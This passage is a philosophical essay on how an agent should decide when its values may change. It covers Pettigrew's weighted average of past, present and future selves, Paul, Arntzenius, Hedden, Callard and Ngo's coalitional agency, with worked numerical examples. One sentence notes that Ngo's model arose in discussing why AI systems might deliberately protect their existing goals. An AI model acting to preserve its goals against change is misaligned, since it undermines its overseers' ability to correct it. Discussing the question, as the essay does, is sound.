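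Acting today is also better than waiting at the other weights. If tomorrow's self has weight $w$, project A today is worth $10(1-w)$, project B today is worth $10w$, and waiting is worth $9w$. An agent that cares mostly about tomorrow's self should do B today rather than wait for that self to choose it.

Waiting becomes useful again if the agent doesn't know what its later self will want. Suppose the agent gives tomorrow's self a weight of 0.8, and that self is equally likely to keep $U_A$ or to acquire $U_B$. Project A today is then worth 6, project B today is worth 4, and waiting is worth 8.1. By waiting, the agent learns what its later self wants, which matters because that self has most of the weight, but it still learns nothing about its present values.

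### Choosing the weights

For Aneri the weights decide everything. In Pettigrew's figures, her past and present selves value a police career at 2 and her future police self would value it at 18, while conservation is worth 6 to all her selves. If her future police self has weight $\alpha$, the police career is worth

$$2(1-\alpha) + 18\alpha = 2 + 16\alpha,$$

which is more than 6 only if $\alpha$ is above 1/4. With equal weights of one third, she should join the police.

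Pettigrew objects that equal weights, though they look fair, would often require people to adapt their values to their circumstances, as the Stoics advised. Suppose a woman can resist the oppression in her society or learn to approve of it. Resistance would improve society a little and is worth 6 to each of her three selves. Acquiescence is worth 2 to her past and present selves and 18 to the future self who has come to approve. These are the same numbers as in Aneri's case, and with equal weights she should acquiesce, because the total is 22 rather than 18. Giving no weight to selves with abhorrent values would block that conclusion, but it wouldn't help someone who sells out without adopting abhorrent values. A person forced to weigh all her selves equally might also feel that her decisions were no longer her own.

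Pettigrew therefore allows the present self to give more weight to selves that are closely connected to it, for example through shared memories, beliefs or values. He applies this to Fernando, who can sign up now to have a tenth of his pension donated to effective charities after he retires, but who expects that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children. If the weight of his retired self depended only on how far off retirement was, a strong enough future preference could outweigh his present one. Pettigrew replies that the stronger the future preference is, the further the retired self's values are from Fernando's present values, and the less weight that self gets.

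Whether this protects Fernando depends on how quickly the weight falls. Suppose his present self prefers donating by 10 units and his retired self will prefer the opposite by $x$. If the retired self has $10/(10+x)$ times the present self's weight, its preference counts for less than 10 however large $x$ becomes. If the weight falls only as the square root of that fraction, then at $x = 990$ the preference counts for 99 and Fernando shouldn't sign. Closeness of values is a reasonable consideration, but it doesn't determine how quickly the weight should fall.

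The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to choose partly based on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, at least when the earlier self made sacrifices. He gives the example of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni is almost evenly split on whether to go, and it seems perfectly reasonable for her to let her grandmother's wish tip the decision. A person might feel a similar debt to a younger self who practised the violin every morning.

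Weights that favour nearby selves also shift as time passes. Today's self would pay a small fee for a contract that guaranteed project A tomorrow. Tomorrow's self, giving the larger weight to itself, would pay another fee to cancel it. The agent would end up with no contract after paying two fees, which is worse by both functions than never having signed. Pettigrew grants that someone could exploit such an agent but denies that the agent is therefore irrational, because the two selves share no standard for judging the whole sequence. That seems right, though both selves could still gain by agreeing not to pay.

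A further objection is that the formula's result can depend on how finely the agent describes the outcomes. Pettigrew illustrates this with Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home. Staying at home is worth 0 to both. Maura would value a biography of the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and is 75 percent sure the film is the biography. Noni's utilities and probabilities are the other way round. Each expects the film to be worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, so the average is also 1 and they should go. But if they first average their utilities for each kind of film, both kinds come out at −1 and they should stay at home. Pettigrew shows that the same reversal can arise among the selves of one person deciding whether to adopt a child. He thinks his solution can withstand this objection, but an agent that uses the formula at least has to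 fix the level of detail before it compares its options.

### When the new life is hard to imagine

Aneri can put numbers on her future as a police officer, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't do this for some of life's largest choices. Someone may have to go through an experience to learn what it is like, and the experience may also change what she cares about most. Paul's examples include having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. All the vampires say they love it, but a human can't imagine what being one is like.

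One reply is that the chooser can treat the unknown utility like any other unknown quantity. She can ask many parents how their lives have gone, estimate probabilities, and calculate an expected value, much as the agent with program C does. Paul objects that a person who bases such a decision on statistics alone isn't choosing from her own point of view. Paul suggests that she instead decide whether she wants to discover what the new life and the new preferences will be like.

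Good statistics would reduce the chooser's ignorance, but they would not settle whose values should count. Pettigrew, who spent more than a decade deciding whether to adopt, says some of his friends began to value time with their child above time with their friends once they became parents. Even if he were certain his values would change in the same way, he would still have to decide whether to judge parenthood by his present values or his later ones. Paul's suggestion helps someone who wants to find out what their later life will be like, but it gives less guidance to someone like Pyotr, who knows quite well what his will be like and dislikes it.

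### Matching later desires or ignoring them

In 2008, Frank Arntzenius proposed a principle he called desire reflection. Roughly, a rational agent shouldn't be able to foresee that its desires will change in a way that makes it regret its present decision. It should value an option now at the average of the values it expects to assign it later. Effie meets this condition, but the agent whose values change from $U_A$ to $U_B$ doesn't, because it values project B at 0 today and knows that it will value it highly tomorrow.

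The principle is attractive for an agent that will only gain information, since a foreseeable regret would mean that the agent had failed to use something it already knew. But it is too demanding as a rule for every agent. To satisfy it, young Pyotr would have to start valuing his estates as soon as he foresaw that he would value them later, and so would bring about the change he fears.

In 2015, Brian Hedden argued for the opposite extreme, time-slice rationality, which holds that what an agent ought rationally to do depends only on its state of mind at the time. Its beliefs about its past and future selves matter in the same way as its beliefs about other people. On this view, young Pyotr is right to sign and the older Pyotr may be right to try to undo it. If they waste money on lawyers, neither need have reasoned badly, just as two neighbours can fail to cooperate without either reasoning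 badly.

Hedden's view still allows the agent with program C to trust tomorrow's self, as it would trust a stranger who had seen the program's output. But on this view the agent has no general duty to serve a later self that wants something else. If today's self cares only about $U_A$, a contract for project A tomorrow is worth 9 to it, and leaving tomorrow's self free to choose is worth nothing. Today's self may also care about tomorrow's self, as people care about their friends, in which case its present desires include something like the weights.

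Pettigrew considers a similar objection, that a person's present utilities already include how much she cares about her other selves, so there is nothing left to average. He replies that what she values now differs from what she should use to decide. Aneri values self-direction today, but that doesn't settle how much her decision should reflect it. The two accounts can be equivalent for predicting or designing an agent's choices, because the same weights can describe either what the agent cares about or what it owes to its other selves. They differ on whether a self that gives its successors no weight has made a mistake.

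### Telling discovery from change

An agent rarely knows in advance whether it is about to find out what it values or to start valuing something else. In either case, its later self may say "now I see what matters." Several ideas already discussed can serve as tests, though none is decisive.

Under Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, an agent that is honestly learning its values can't expect them to move one way on average. Pyotr fails this test because he knows which way his will move. Either his values are about to change, or he already has evidence that the bourgeois are right and hasn't taken it into account. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because an agent that let a draw from an urn decide what it believed about its values would also pass.

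**Do the new values depend on what the agent chooses?** The output of program C is the same whichever project the agent prefers. Pettigrew cites research which found that police training changes trainees' values, so Aneri would probably not come to prize conformity if she worked in conservation. That suggests police work would shape her values more than reveal them. But some discoveries also depend on circumstances. Someone who never hears music can't find out that she loves it. A fairer test would be whether people who try both jobs end up agreeing about them, whichever they try first.

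We can tell a change in values from temptation by asking whether the agent is still in conflict with itself. Bill, a lifelong atheist, has always been proud of facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Brenda, also a lifelong atheist, is overwhelmed by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a visit to the Vatican and returns to it every day. She converts, has a car accident on the way home, and asks for a priest as she is dying. Pettigrew thinks Brenda's values have changed, while Bill's probably haven't. Fear is interfering with the usual connection between what Bill values and what he does, and he feels the conflict. The test doesn't show whether Brenda has discovered something.

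Whether the agent will be glad afterwards is a poor test of a choice. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. She should wait, even though she knows that if she conceives now she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait. She would be just as glad of a child conceived later. Her attachment to the child creates her approval, so the approval is no evidence that the choice was right. Carlsmith's worry that brainwashing might leave its victim grateful has the same basis.

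If the tests leave the agent unsure, it can weigh the two possibilities. Suppose that tomorrow's self will either have discovered the agent's values by running C or have come to value outcomes by $U_B$. A changed self does project B whatever C outputs, like the unreliable self that was obsessed with B, so waiting again beats starting project A today if the probability of discovery is above 4/9. The escape clause that requires a proof that C outputs 1 also helps, because it allows tomorrow's self to act on a discovery but not on a mere change, provided that C defines the agent's present values.

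### Learning to value something

Some changes don't fit either description. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music but doesn't yet. The symphonies bore her, and she promises herself chocolate for staying awake. She is working towards loving music and thinks she will see something that she now misses, so she is neither finding out that she loved it all along nor waiting for a change to happen to her.

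Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic. They rest partly on something she can already appreciate, such as the chocolate or a good grade, and partly on a value she grasps only dimly. She knows that her present reason for listening is inadequate, and she expects to have a better one later. On this view, the later self, who appreciates music, sets the standard for judging the effort. An ambitious student who wants only the grade already understands what she is after, so she is not aspiring in Callard's sense.

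Petersen doubts that there is a sharp line between discovering one's ends and specifying them, which supports the same conclusion. The student begins with a vague end, such as responding to whatever is good in music, and what she hears makes it more definite. Indexed utility would require some fact to settle already which utility function is hers. The weighted average treats her later love of music as the wish of another self, competing with her present boredom. Neither approach captures her sense that she is missing something now.

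An aspirant can still be mistaken. Someone may work just as patiently at becoming a connoisseur of cruelty, with the same faith that he will later see the point of it. His later enthusiasm can't settle whether he learned to see a value or trained himself to enjoy a vice, for the same reason that Deborah's gladness couldn't. This is a reason to aspire in reversible steps. A music student can stop after a term, but someone who sells her house to found an opera company has staked her home on the judgement of a future self she doesn't yet understand.

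### An agent as a coalition of goals

The AI researcher Richard Ngo would drop the assumption that a single utility function has to represent the whole agent. He proposes modelling an agent as a coalition of goals, or of smaller agents with those goals, that compete and cooperate. *Coalitional agency* introduces this model while discussing why AI systems might deliberately protect their existing goals.

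Dividing a cake illustrates Ngo's case against weighted averages. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and each values a share in proportion to its size. If they merge into one agent that maximizes a weighted average of their utilities, any difference in the weights gives the whole cake to one of them. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care who gets it. No choice of weights lets them agree to value a fair division.

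The agent whose values change has the same difficulty. Suppose it could divide its effort today, with half the effort yielding half the value. An even split would give each self 5, for a weighted average of 5. Putting everything into project A gives a weighted average of 6, so the agent does that and tomorrow's self gets nothing. Averaging also gives each self a reason to exaggerate. If tomorrow's self could convince the agent that project B was worth 20, B would score 0.4 × 20 = 8 and be chosen. Ngo therefore prefers procedures in which each member does best by being honest, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose.

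Critics answer that whenever a coalition leaves no possible gain unused, maximizing some weighted sum of its members' utilities, perhaps after a lottery, would have led to the same result. Ngo replies that real members can't build an agent to maximize that sum without trusting somebody with power over the rest, and that they may reasonably accept some inefficiency to keep a share of control. This describes a marriage or a democracy well. It may also suit the woman who has musical and medical ambitions at the same time, each strong enough to stop her from giving all her time to the other.

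It suits Pyotr less well, because young Pyotr can bind the older man, who isn't there to object, and the younger man will be gone by the time the older one could retaliate. Today's self could put half its effort into project A and leave the other half for tomorrow, but tomorrow's self can offer it nothing in return. A coalition of successive selves therefore needs either a present self that already cares about fairness or an outsider, such as Anna, to enforce the terms.

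In a later post, *On Goal-Models*, Ngo questions whether goals usually take the form of utility functions, which score every possible world. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral can work towards a detailed picture of how its parts should fit together without knowing how to score two buildings that both fall far short of it. Ngo suggests that people choose such goals to fit their identities, meaning their conceptions of themselves as good, successful or loved, and that they adjust their lives to keep those conceptions true.

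This could explain how a person's values can change a great deal without any step feeling like a betrayal. If Pyotr thinks of himself as a responsible man, he might give his money away at twenty-five and guard the family estate at fifty, and feel at both ages that he was being true to himself. But Ngo notes that people avoid evidence that threatens their identities, so an agent guided by its identity could miss a discovery about its own values. He calls the idea inchoate, and it doesn't yet provide a way to choose between a small chance of the cathedral and a good chance of a chapel.
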